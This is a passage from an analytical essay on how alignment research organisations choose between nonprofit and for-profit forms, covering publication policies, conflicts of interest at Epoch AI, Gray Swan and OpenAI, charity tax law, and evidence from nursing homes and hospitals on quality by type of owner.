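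Soares also wanted his colleagues to think more freely. Some had noticed themselves avoiding ideas that might be dangerous, because they had not had time to consider the consequences. They reported that their brainstorming went further at retreats where everyone agreed to keep the discussion private. The new policy let them have the idea first and decide later whether it was safe to share. Soares also argued that early, half-formed work was of little use to other researchers and that explaining it to them took time away from research.

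The drawbacks he listed would apply to any secretive research group. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, get useful criticism from outside, and show donors that its work deserved support, and it would be slower to help other researchers make progress. He expected these drawbacks to be substantial and said MIRI could now accept them partly because money was less of a constraint than before. Hiring continued at first, and MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reported three new research staff since its 2017 fundraiser.

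| | Conjecture, 2022 | MIRI, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Company | Nonprofit |
| Default | No disclosure | No disclosure |
| Main stated danger | Faster progress towards general AI | Insights that could make AI more capable |
| Who approved a release | Project members, with Leahy or outside researchers | MIRI, by an explicit decision; the announcement named no decision-maker |
| Role for outsiders | A strong majority had to approve publication | None in the announcement |

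Conjecture, a company, and MIRI, a nonprofit, chose nearly the same publication default, so legal form cannot explain it. The founders' views about the danger of AI research explain it better. Conjecture was more open about its procedure, because it published who could block a release and what would happen to people who broke the rules. MIRI gave a fuller account of its reasons.

MIRI's policy does not fit easily with the Treasury regulation, which has no exception for information that is dangerous to publish. However, the regulation gives the search for a cure as an example of research that benefits the public, and that example does not mention publication. A charity could argue by analogy that work to prevent an AI catastrophe benefits the public even if the details stay private. The argument is stronger for MIRI than for a charity whose sponsor wanted secrecy, because no company gained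 from MIRI's secrecy. A cautious lawyer would still want a charity making this argument to publish something.

In December 2020 MIRI said the research behind the new policy had largely failed. It had published almost none of the technical details, so researchers elsewhere could learn little from the failure and had no way to judge whether MIRI had given up too early.

### What safety companies publish

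Goodfire, an investor-backed PBC, publishes a good deal. Much of its early work used sparse autoencoders, smaller neural networks that break a model's internal activity into features people can interpret, such as a topic or a tone of voice. Goodfire's *Research* page lists two such studies from late 2024, on Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.3 models. In April 2025 Goodfire released sparse autoencoders for two Llama models as open source, so other researchers could run them without becoming customers. Its page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, also includes datasets.

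A more recent method, BSF, is also public in some detail. TechTalks explained in *Inside BSF* that the method looks for groups of related directions in a model's activity, because one direction often captures only a single variant of an idea. Another company could probably start building its own version from a description like this.

Goodfire publishes papers, but its openness has limits. In 2025 it announced partnerships on genomic medicine and materials design, and partners in such fields often want to keep their data and results confidential. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether Goodfire has applied for patents, since an application can stay secret for 18 months. By contrast, Safe Superintelligence has published very little.

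The large AI developers publish safety research as well. Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted 80 relevant papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Anthropic was a PBC, Google DeepMind was a subsidiary of an ordinary company, and OpenAI was controlled by a nonprofit, so all three forms allowed some publication. The count excludes independent nonprofits and is not adjusted for the number of researchers at each organisation, so it does not show which type publishes more for its size. It also does not show how many results each lab withheld.

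### Evidence from medicine

Medicine offers better evidence because researchers often register a trial before they know its result, so others can later check whether it was published. Christopher Jones and colleagues (2013), in *Non-publication of large randomized clinical trials*, followed 585 registered trials with at least 500 participants each. Several years after completion, 32 per cent of the trials with industry funding were still unpublished, compared with 18 per cent of the others. Industry funding may not be the cause of this difference, since companies may, for example, test different treatments from universities and drop more of them.

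Selective publication can also distort what doctors believe. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the published literature with the US drug regulator's files on 74 trials sponsored by drug companies. The regulator had judged 38 of the trials positive, and the companies published all but one of these. Of the other 36, they left 22 unpublished and published 11 as if the drug had worked. The study did not examine trials sponsored by charities, so it cannot show whether charities would have behaved better.

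Industry ties also affect academics. For *Withholding Research Results in Academic Life Science* (1997), David Blumenthal and colleagues surveyed 3,394 life scientists at 50 leading American universities, and 2,167 replied. About 20 per cent said they had delayed publication by more than six months at least once in the previous three years. Scientists with industry research links were more likely to have done so, and those commercialising their own work were more likely still. Patent applications were the most common reason, but more than a quarter of those who had delayed publication said they wanted to slow the spread of undesired results. The true share could be higher, because some scientists may not admit to this in a survey.

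Publication rules can affect whether results are published more than the type of funder does. European rules require sponsors of drug trials to post their results on a public register, generally within a year. *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Goldacre et al., 2018) found that commercial sponsors had done so for 68 per cent of trials with results due, compared with 11 per cent for non-commercial sponsors, mostly universities and hospitals. Companies have staff who deal with regulators, while a university may leave the paperwork to a researcher who has moved on to another project.

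Alignment research has no register of experiments. Whether it is a company or a charity, a lab that tests ten safety methods and publishes only the two that worked leaves no public record of the other eight. A funder could change this for its own grants by asking labs to list their planned experiments in advance and report what happened to each one when the grant ends.

### Products as a way to spread a method

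Companies can reply that publishing a paper does not by itself give people a method they can use. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* observed that most interpretability research had appeared only as papers or, at best, as tools for browsing a model's features. The company built a chat interface that let people adjust a Llama model's features and see how its answers changed, arguing that people needed to try the technique to understand what it could and could not do.

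Computing power is another obstacle. To study a large model in this way, researchers have to run it on a great deal of text, record its internal activity and train a sparse autoencoder on the recordings. Contrary Research, which belongs to a venture capital firm, identified computing power and efficient code as the bottlenecks. Goodfire's Ember, released in December 2024, let customers use the results over the internet without doing this work themselves. A university student without access to expensive chips could gain more from such a service than from a paper she could not afford to reproduce.

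This case for products is strongest when the company also publishes the method. Customers may be unable to check how a hosted tool works, and the company can change it, raise its price or shut it down.

Genetics allows a comparison between selling access to data and publishing it. Around 2000, the company Celera sequenced human genes and sold access to its data under restrictive terms, while the public Human Genome Project put its sequences online for free. *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Heidi Williams, 2013) compared genes that Celera had held with genes that had always been public. It found that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30 per cent, even though the public project released all the sequences within about two years.

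Patents on genes did not have the same effect. Bhaven Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, found no important reduction in later research on patented genes. One possible reason is that a patent owner has to publish the invention, while Celera's customers had to accept its terms before they could see the data. This suggests that an alignment company's patent on a safety method would do less harm to other researchers than a contract that stops its customers from sharing what they learn.

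## Paying customers and conflicts of interest

A customer can change a lab's research without asking for a false result. Whoever pays for a project has a say in what the lab studies, how its staff spend their time and what they may publish, and the lab usually wants the customer to come back. Charities that sell services face the same pressures as companies.

### How a sale changes the work

The hypothetical lab from the earlier examples has 25 staff, who cost $250,000 each a year. Suppose an AI developer offers it $1 million a year to test whether users can trick new models into giving dangerous instructions. The fee pays for four people. If three can do the work, the lab has $250,000 left for research it chooses. If the developer keeps changing the models and the deadlines, the work may take six people, and the lab's other funders would pay for two of them.

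The developer also chose the question. With a release a few weeks away, its managers mainly want to know whether this model is ready. They have less reason to pay for a study of how their training methods might fail in five years, even if that study matters more for alignment.

Testers often need access to unreleased models, which developers usually give only to people who sign a confidentiality agreement. The people who know most about a flaw may therefore be unable to discuss it. A contract can also stop a lab from naming its customer.

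When several people's jobs depend on a contract, a researcher who finds a flaw that would embarrass the customer may soften her wording without being told to. Medicine offers some evidence of this kind of bias. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, a medical research network, Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that drug and device studies funded by manufacturers reported favourable results about 27 per cent more often than other studies. Part of the gap may come from which products companies choose to test.

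AI developers differ somewhat from drug companies, though. A developer that orders a private test before a release often wants to hear about flaws, because users would otherwise find them. The pressure on the tester to please the developer is probably strongest when the developer plans to publish the result.

### What customers add

Customers also have a reason to check that a method works. A donor may only read a report, while a company that installs a filter against malicious prompts will notice if attacks get through.

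Gray Swan sells tools for attacking and protecting AI models, and grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University. *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026), the company's announcement of a $40 million funding round, describes a continuous competition in which more than 15,000 people try to break AI models. The competition has produced over a million records of attacks, which the company uses to train its products. These are Gray Swan's own figures, but few academic groups could collect data on that scale. However, customers can only test for problems they already have, so someone who buys a security filter today can't find out whether it would catch deception by a much more capable future model.

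Sales can also make a charity less dependent on a few donors. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, publishes a list of gifts of $70,000 or more. These total about $50 million since 2022, and Coefficient Giving recommended about 96 per cent of that. If Coefficient lost interest, Epoch would need other income quickly. Epoch's clients include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, the UK government and an investment fund, but it does not publish what they pay, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the lost funding they could replace.

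### How US law treats a charity's sales

A US charity owes tax on profit from an unrelated business, meaning a trade it carries on regularly that does not contribute importantly to its charitable purpose. Such a trade is still unrelated if the charity needs the money for charitable work. For example, an alignment charity that rents spare computing power to a games company owes the usual 21 per cent on any profit above $1,000.

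If the charity charges for a course on AI safety, the income is probably related to its charitable purpose and free of tax. Dividends, interest and most royalties are generally exempt too, so a charity that licenses a patent usually pays no tax on the income. Income from contract research can be related or unrelated, and the IRS treats it as unrelated when a sponsor pays for commercial secrecy.

The larger danger for a charity with paying customers is losing its tax exemption. A charity must operate primarily for charitable purposes, but the law sets no percentage at which trade becomes too much. Universities and hospitals get much of their income from fees and remain charities. Courts look at how commercial the whole operation is. In 1978 the US Tax Court upheld the IRS's refusal to exempt B.S.W. Group, which planned to arrange consulting for other nonprofits. The group would have competed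 with ordinary consultancies, had no plan to charge less than cost and did not seek donations.

An alignment charity that only consulted for AI developers at market rates would look rather similar to B.S.W. Group. Charging less would not easily solve the problem, because the charity would then be subsidising a private company. For this reason, Epoch aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, and it puts any profit into its mission, mainly its public research. Epoch is also much easier to defend as a charity than B.S.W. Group was, because most of its money comes from donations and it publishes most of its work.

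Having one large customer can also make it harder for a charity to show the broad public support it needs to avoid the strict rules for private foundations. One of the two usual tests includes fees from related work, but the amount counted from any one customer in a year is capped at 1 per cent of the charity's total support or $5,000, whichever is greater. If a charity receives $10 million in support in a year, including $3 million in fees from one AI developer, only $100,000 of those fees counts as public support. The charity might still pass the other test, which is based mainly on donations and government grants.

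### Epoch AI and OpenAI's maths problems

In November 2024, Epoch announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. More than 60 mathematicians helped write it. Most of the problems are secret, since a high score means little if a model has already seen the answers. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it had solved 25.2 per cent of the problems, compared with 2 per cent for the best earlier model. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support for the benchmark only after that announcement.

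In January 2025 a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, pointed out that the funding had been disclosed late and that many contributors had not known about it. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* (Meyer, 2025) described critics seizing on a scandal.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out its terms with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a planned set of 50, which Epoch would withhold. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

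Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November announcement and received permission shortly before OpenAI announced o3. This explains why Epoch kept quiet in public, but not why so many of the mathematicians were unaware, since by Epoch's own account the contract allowed it to tell them that an AI company was paying. Some might have declined to take part, or asked for more money, if they had known.

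According to The Decoder, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted mistakes and said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems. Critics doubted that a verbal promise was enough. An Effective Altruism Forum user named bruce noted that the set of 50 problems did not exist yet. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

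When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10 per cent, lower than in OpenAI's earlier test. The gap does not show that OpenAI had trained on the problems, because the earlier test may have used more computing power, the released model was different, and Epoch had added problems since. Outsiders learned about the gap because the contract let Epoch run its own tests and publish the results. That right was probably more useful to them than an earlier disclosure would have been.

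Withholding solutions is a weaker protection than it sounds, because OpenAI still gets the 50 problems and could pay mathematicians to solve them. The arrangement may also be unfair to competitors. Epoch has since worked with Google DeepMind to evaluate a mathematics assistant on FrontierMath, even though OpenAI owns 300 of the benchmark's problems and has most of the answers.

Epoch has promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start, and to disclose both publicly. Before accepting a partner, it now asks whether it will have full editorial independence. It still works with OpenAI, and its 2026 project list includes an audit of FrontierMath's data.

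### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and have outside auditors check them. Hendrycks also co-founded Gray Swan.

Gray Swan launched publicly in July 2024, while legislators were still debating the bill. Three days later Pirate Wires (2024), a technology and politics site, argued that Gray Swan's tools seemed well suited to supplying the data auditors would need, and that Hendrycks might therefore profit from a law his organisation was promoting.

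Gray Swan (2024) replied within a week that it took no position on SB 1047, was not an auditing company and would not design products to meet the bill's requirements. It also said that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake and become an unpaid adviser to avoid even the appearance of a conflict. Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to the bill, valued the stake at about $20 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

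The critics had a reasonable point about the incentive. Even if Gray Swan never sold an audit, a law that made developers prove their models were safe would probably have increased demand for testing tools. There is much less reason to think that money explained Hendrycks's support for the bill. He had been warning about catastrophic AI risk since before Gray Swan existed, and he gave up his shares while the bill that might have raised their value could still become law. According to TIME, he had also taken a salary of $1 and no shares as an adviser to Elon Musk's AI company, xAI.

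The timing of his divestment still hurt him. If he had given up the shares before his organisation sponsored the bill, Pirate Wires would have had little to report. By July, opponents could use the stake to discredit the bill, and Fortune (2024) was still recounting the criticism in November.

### Zico Kolter and OpenAI's safety committee

Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, is another co-founder of Gray Swan and its chief scientist. He joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 and the next month became chair of its Safety and Security Committee, which can delay or stop a model's release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left the committee at the same time, seemingly over concerns about conflicts of interest, Fortune reported.

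OpenAI is one of Gray Swan's customers. Gray Swan's work also appears in 11 recent system cards from OpenAI and other developers, which report on a model's tests and safeguards. Its standing with leading AI developers was central to the announcement of its $40 million funding round, so OpenAI's business is probably worth more to Gray Swan than the fees alone. Kolter therefore oversees safety at a company whose goodwill helps his own business.

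The conflict could push him either way. He might hesitate to delay a release for fear of upsetting a customer, or he might ask for more testing of the kind Gray Swan sells. He might also have to judge evidence that his own colleagues produced.

OpenAI disclosed the connection when Kolter joined its board, describing him as Gray Swan's chief technical adviser. The announcement of Gray Swan's 2026 funding round quoted him as chief scientist and named OpenAI as a customer, but did not mention his role at OpenAI. *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel may have one of the most* (O'Brien, 2025), an Associated Press interview with Kolter about the committee, did not mention Gray Swan.

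When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the California Attorney General (2025) made it a condition that the committee's chair sit on the nonprofit's board and not on the company's. Under Delaware's terms (Delaware News, 2025), the committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. These rules protect Kolter, as chair, from pressure to put OpenAI's shareholders first, but they do not address his interest in Gray Swan. OpenAI must also have conflict-of-interest policies, though it is not clear from its public announcements whether Kolter steps aside when Gray Swan's work comes up.

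Kolter told O'Brien that the committee could ask for delays, but would not say whether it had done so. He later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested two delays and that nobody had pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring. The testimony is some evidence that he would inconvenience a customer, although the reasons for the delays are not public.

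The same critics were more worried about two newer directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, whose companies buy from OpenAI. They want OpenAI to explain how it decides whether a director is independent. Gray Swan's conflict of interest is arguably harder to manage, since it sells to OpenAI and could lose revenue if it falls out of favour, while a customer can usually switch suppliers.

### Comparing the remedies

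| Remedy | What it changes | What remains | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Readers can allow for the interest | The interest itself | Epoch since January 2025 |
| Recusal | The person takes no part in the decision | Influence over colleagues | Paul Christiano |
| Divestment | The person no longer gains financially | Friendships and reputation | Hendrycks |
| Income cap | The group can afford to lose a customer | Pressure on smaller contracts | FAR.AI |
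| Separate teams | Customers have less contact with researchers | A shared budget and chief executive | Connor Leahy's plan for Conjecture |

Disclosure is the easiest remedy for a conflict of interest, but it has the weakest effect on behaviour. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more if the guesses were high. When the advisers had to reveal this, they gave even higher figures, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. Scientists who publish their methods and data give readers more to check than those advisers did, but a disclosure statement is still a poor substitute for a reproducible result.

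Recusal can deprive an organisation of the expertise it hired someone for. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation announced that in his government role he would recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all evaluations of AI models, including other companies' models, so the centre can no longer use him for the testing he used to work on. Kolter could not recuse himself from all of OpenAI's safety decisions and remain chair of its safety committee, but he could step aside when the committee discusses Gray Swan's contracts or test results.

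Divestment removes a founder's financial conflict of interest, but few founders will give up shares worth millions. The nearest equivalent for an organisation is to limit its income from AI developers. Under FAR.AI's 10 per cent cap, a charity with revenue of $10 million could take $1 million from developers, and it could probably survive losing all of that. A security company that mainly serves AI developers could not accept the same limit, but Gray Swan, which has more than 20 customers, could perhaps limit its income from any one of them.

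Separating research and product teams helps only if the researchers also have their own funding, and Conjecture's two teams shared the same funds. A lab could instead set aside two years of research salaries when it signs a large contract, so that researchers would not immediately lose their jobs if the customer left.

### Donors with shares in AI companies

Philanthropy has the same problem, though it is less visible. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. Eric Schmidt also took part, as did Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation Good Ventures is Coefficient Giving's main funder. All three have since supported Epoch, which compares Anthropic's models with its competitors', either directly or through organisations they fund. They may have sold or given away some of their shares since 2021, and nothing suggests that any of them has tried to influence a result. But a grantee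 that depends on them might hesitate to publish something that could hurt Anthropic.

The three men invested in Anthropic, which presented itself as concerned with safety, and have also paid for research that could embarrass it. If they give their gains away, a rise in Anthropic's value mostly means more money for charity. This removes much of the personal financial motive, but the field's budget then depends on the success of a company that its researchers are supposed to examine.

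The OpenAI Foundation is a larger example. It makes grants and owns a stake in OpenAI that Not For Private Gain valued at close to $200 billion, so a 1 per cent fall in OpenAI's value would cost it about $2 billion. If the foundation funds a group that studies OpenAI's models, it has a strong financial interest in the group's findings.

A research group's investments can create a conflict of interest. Epoch invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, which it says will give it more money in the situations where its work matters most. It discloses this on its funding page, but its reports on AI progress could in principle affect the price of those shares.

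Donors can reduce the pressure by publishing their holdings and by making long grants without conditions. Coefficient's $22.7 million grant to Epoch in October 2026 is for general support, so Epoch can decide how to spend it. A group with funding for several years can publish an awkward result without needing its donor's approval soon afterward, although it will eventually have to ask for more money.

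## Why buyers might trust a nonprofit more

Economists have argued for decades that nonprofit status can make an organisation more trustworthy when buyers cannot judge what they are buying. However, a charity that sells to AI developers needs its customers' goodwill as much as a company does.

### Contract failure

Henry Hansmann, a legal scholar, set out the argument in 1980. Markets work well when buyers can compare offers and check afterwards that they got what they paid for. When they can't, a seller can charge for good work and deliver poor work. Hansmann called this contract failure. The managers of a nonprofit aren't allowed to keep the money they save by cheating, so they have less reason to cheat. Buyers who know this may prefer a nonprofit even if its staff are no more honest than anyone else.

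The clearest case of contract failure is a donor who pays a relief organisation to feed people in another country whom the donor will never meet. Hansmann thought contract failure was much weaker for services that nonprofits sell. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, went further, arguing that the idea explains why donors choose nonprofits but confuses the analysis of nonprofits that serve customers.

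Alignment research has some of the same difficulty. If a lab reports that it found no sign of deception in an AI model, the report may read the same whether the lab searched for three months or three weeks.

### Glaeser and Shleifer's model

*Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) models a founder who chooses nonprofit or for-profit status, sells a product and collects the price, and only then decides how good the product will be. In the model, a court cannot verify the quality, so a disappointed buyer has no remedy.

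Buyers know all this and pay for the quality they expect. In slightly simplified notation, the price is z − m(Q − e), where z is the price of a product of full quality Q, e is the quality buyers expect, and m measures how much they care about quality. Each improvement in quality costs more than the last.

The founder of a company takes the whole surplus as income. The founder of a nonprofit can enjoy it only as perks, such as better offices or longer holidays, and each dollar of these is worth a fraction d of a dollar in cash. Both founders also lose b for every unit by which quality falls short of Q, either because their reputation suffers or because they care about the buyers.

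A company's founder therefore improves the product until the next unit of quality costs b. A nonprofit's founder gives up only d for each dollar she spends on quality, so she continues until the next unit costs b/d, which is 2b if d is one half. The nonprofit's product is of higher quality, and buyers who foresee this pay more.

The founder would lose (1 − d) times the nonprofit's surplus by taking it as perquisites. She chooses nonprofit status if she gains more than that from being able to promise better work and charge the higher price. The model explains why nonprofits exist without relying on tax relief, and Glaeser and Shleifer pointed out that the Sierra Club and other nonprofits were older than the US income tax.

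### A simplified example

This example uses invented numbers and only two levels of quality. A lab tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Sound work costs the lab $300,000 and sells for $500,000. Quietly skipping the hardest checks cuts the cost to $200,000, but the work sells for only $280,000 once buyers expect this. The founder would dislike cutting corners as much as losing $60,000, and she values each dollar of a nonprofit's surplus at 50 cents.

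Suppose buyers pay $500,000. In a company, she gains $200,000 from sound work. Cutting corners leaves her $300,000, minus $60,000 for her guilty conscience, or $240,000, so she cuts corners. In a nonprofit, the money left over is worth half as much to her. Sound work is then worth $100,000 and cutting corners is worth $150,000 minus $60,000, or $90,000, so she does the work properly.

Buyers foresee both decisions and offer the company only $280,000. Its founder cuts corners and ends up with $20,000. The nonprofit gets the full price, and its founder ends up with $100,000. In the model, buyers' trust is worth $180,000 to her, but taking the surplus as perquisites costs her $100,000.

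The answer changes with the value she places on the nonprofit's surplus:

| Value to her of $1 of surplus | What she does in a nonprofit | Her gain from a nonprofit | Her gain from a company | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cents | Cuts corners, so buyers pay $280,000 | $4,000 | $20,000 | Company |
| 50 cents | Sound work | $100,000 | $20,000 | Nonprofit |
| 20 cents | Sound work | $40,000 | $20,000 | Nonprofit |
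| 5 cents | Sound work | $10,000 | $20,000 | Company |

If each dollar of a nonprofit's surplus is worth only 5 cents to its founder, buyers could still trust it, but she has too little to gain from running it. Glaeser and Shleifer concluded that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit, because its founder would have little use for more perquisites. If each dollar is worth 80 cents to her, she gains by cutting corners, and buyers stop trusting the nonprofit. Alignment charities can legally pay salaries close to those in industry. The more easily a founder can turn a surplus into higher pay for herself, the less her organisation's nonprofit status should reassure buyers.

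Her scruples also matter, because nonprofit status weakens the financial incentive to cut corners but can't replace conscience or reputation. If cutting corners did not trouble her, she would do it in either form, since half of $300,000 is more than half of $200,000. If she would give up $120,000 to avoid cutting corners, she would do sound work even in a company. Once buyers knew this, a company would earn her $200,000, twice as much as the nonprofit. Glaeser and Shleifer's example was Mother Teresa, who could presumably have run a for-profit firm without losing anyone's trust. When Connor Leahy offered his own continued control as Conjecture's safeguard, he was asking outsiders to trust him in a similar way.

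### Objections to the theory

*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), in the American Business Law Journal, argues that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy. It says it is a mistake to compare what a nonprofit's manager gains from cheating with what a company's manager gains. The worked example instead compares each founder's gain from cutting corners with her own gain from sound work. The founder without scruples shows why the objection matters, since a smaller reward for cheating does not help if the reward for honest work shrinks just as much.

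Founders might also convert a nonprofit into a for-profit company after buyers have paid for its reputation. Glaeser and Shleifer thought US restrictions on the use of profits after a conversion made nonprofit status a fairly credible promise, though they acknowledged that abuses happened.

Nonprofits can also serve their staff at the expense of their purpose. In *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms*, Glaeser (2002) argued that weak outside control often turns them into something like workers' cooperatives. He saw signs that elite workers had captured hospitals, museums, universities and churches, although all of these still did their basic jobs reasonably well, probably because they had to compete. Senior researchers at an alignment charity could choose the problems they enjoy over the most useful ones, and donors would find this hard to notice.

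### Benefits that reach people who never pay

Even if buyers could judge every result perfectly, a second economic problem would remain because many people who would benefit from alignment research will never buy any. A published safety method is a public good, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to exclude people who have not paid.

Suppose a method for detecting deception costs $1 million to develop and would save each of five AI developers $300,000. Together they would save $1.5 million, but no developer has a reason to pay for it alone, and each would rather wait for another to do it. They might agree to share the cost. But if the method cost $3 million and mainly protected the public from accidents, the developers would still consider only their own $1.5 million in savings and turn it down.

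A lab could keep a safety method secret and sell access to it, but developers who did not buy it would have less safe models, and the public would bear part of the risk. Investors pay for research that the company can charge for, so they will support some alignment work and too little of the rest. They have good reason to fund training that makes a chatbot follow instructions, because it also makes the chatbot easier to sell. Laws that made developers pay for the harm they caused would reduce this underfunding, but a serious accident could cost more than a company is able to pay.

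Donors and governments can pay for research that nobody will buy, though donors too may wait for someone else to give. They can fund companies as well as nonprofits, so the public-good problem does not by itself require a nonprofit. The choice of form still matters because of contract failure, since a donor usually cannot check what an unrestricted gift achieved.

In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, such a gift does not improve a company's work. If a donor gave the company in the example $100,000, its founder would have $100,000 more whether or not she cut corners, so her decision would stay the same. A nonprofit's founder values extra perquisites less as the money grows, so a gift makes her more willing to spend on quality. By the same reasoning, donors give less when a nonprofit has other income, since their money then changes less. City Year, an American youth service charity, at first struggled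 to find private donors, apparently because it already received a lot of public money. An alignment charity that increases its sales to rely less on donors may therefore lose some of them.

### Nursing homes by type of owner

The theory predicts that nonprofits will deliver better quality where buyers can't easily see it. Nursing homes are a good test because residents are often too frail to complain or move, and their families see only part of the care. Glaeser and Shleifer cited research by the economist Burton Weisbrod, who found that for-profit homes used more sedatives, a cheap way to keep patients calm.

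*Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes* (Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 82 studies with results from 1965 to 2003. All statistically significant differences favoured nonprofit homes in 40 of the studies and for-profit homes in three.

| Measure | Nonprofit homes compared with for-profit homes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| More or better-qualified staff | 11% higher | 7% to 14% higher |
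| Odds of pressure ulcers | 9% lower | 17% to 2% lower |
| Odds of physical restraint | 7% lower | 18% lower to 5% higher |
| Failings found by inspectors | 10% lower | 22% lower to 4% higher |

Only the results for staffing and pressure ulcers were statistically significant. The differences are also small and may partly reflect price. *Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany's Nursing Homes* (Geraedts, Harrington and colleagues, 2015) used audits of all 10,168 German homes. For-profit homes provided lower quality in five of six categories but charged about 10 per cent less. This fits Glaeser and Shleifer's model, in which nonprofits are better and more expensive, and some families may have chosen a for-profit home because it was cheaper.

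The main difficulty with such comparisons is that for-profit and nonprofit homes may admit different people. If for-profit homes admit sicker people, their residents will do worse even with equally good care. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* (Ronald, McGregor and colleagues, 2016) describes two American studies that came close to random assignment. Families tend to choose a home nearby, so the studies compared people who lived closer to a nonprofit home with people who lived closer to a for-profit one. They covered new residents of almost 14,000 homes. Both found more hospital admissions from for-profit homes, and one also found worse results for mobility, pain and daily functioning. This method handles differences between residents well, but differences between neighbourhoods could still affect the results.

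Homes that change owners provide another test. In the United States and Sweden, some measures of quality fell after homes became for-profit. Homes that became nonprofit generally improved afterwards, but they had already been improving, so ownership was probably not the only cause. Ronald and colleagues thought the evidence as a whole was strong enough to guide policy, although an editorial published with the 2009 review had implied that it was too weak.

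The mix of homes in a region also matters. For-profit homes tend to be better where most homes are public or nonprofit, while some nonprofits in mostly for-profit regions behave more like their competitors. Public homes often did better than both for-profit and nonprofit ones.

### Hospitals and private equity takeovers

The gap is smaller in hospitals. In 2002, P. J. Devereaux led a review of 15 observational studies covering about 38 million patients. Among adults, the risk of death was about 2 per cent higher in for-profit hospitals than in nonprofit ones. Glaeser and Shleifer suggested that studies of hospitals may find little difference because nonprofits should do better mainly on the kinds of quality that contracts can't specify, which researchers also have trouble measuring.

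Private equity firms buy companies, often with borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within a few years. Their takeovers show what happens when the profit motive gets stronger in a for-profit business. Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, studied about 12,400 for-profit nursing homes in the United States between 2000 and 2017, of which private equity firms bought 1,674. The study followed 4.2 million short-stay patients and compared changes in the homes that private equity bought with those in other homes.

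In a simple comparison, deaths during the stay or the next 90 days rose by 0.3 percentage points, or about 2 per cent, after private equity firms bought the nursing homes. But the nursing homes had also begun to take healthier patients, which hid part of the harm. When the researchers corrected for this using patients' distance from the nursing homes, they found an 11 per cent rise in deaths. Nursing assistants also spent 3 per cent less time with each patient. The effect varied, with small benefits for some patients, and the researchers could not fully rule out that the firms had chosen unusual nursing homes.

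Results elsewhere in medicine are less consistent. *Corporate Profits and the Health of Americans* cites a 25.4 per cent rise in falls, infections and other harmful events at hospitals after private equity firms bought them, compared with other hospitals. *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health* describes research on the quality of care after such purchases as mixed, with some studies finding more deaths and others fewer. Takeovers can also bring investment. *Hospital acquisitions and 30-day mortality after acute myocardial infarction and stroke* reports that in Germany, deaths after heart attacks fell by nearly 10 per cent over the three years after hospital takeovers, and the hospitals became more likely to run a laboratory for treating blocked arteries.

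Two studies found that private equity acquisition of doctors' practices had little effect on quality. *Private Equity Acquisition of Gastroenterology Practices and Colonoscopy Price and Quality* (Arnold, Fulton and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.3 million colonoscopies and found higher prices but no change in quality after acquisition. *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations* (Dixit, Philips and colleagues, 2026) found no meaningful change in hospital admissions and slightly fewer emergency visits. These results fit Glaeser and Shleifer's view that nonprofit status matters less for doctors because patients can easily switch or get a second opinion.

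### Where the comparison with AI safety breaks down

An AI developer can judge alignment research much better than a nursing-home resident can judge care, because it employs experts who can repeat a lab's test on an existing model. Contract failure may therefore be mild for this kind of work. It is more serious for claims about future systems, which nobody can check yet, and for donors, officials and members of the public who read a lab's findings but cannot test them.

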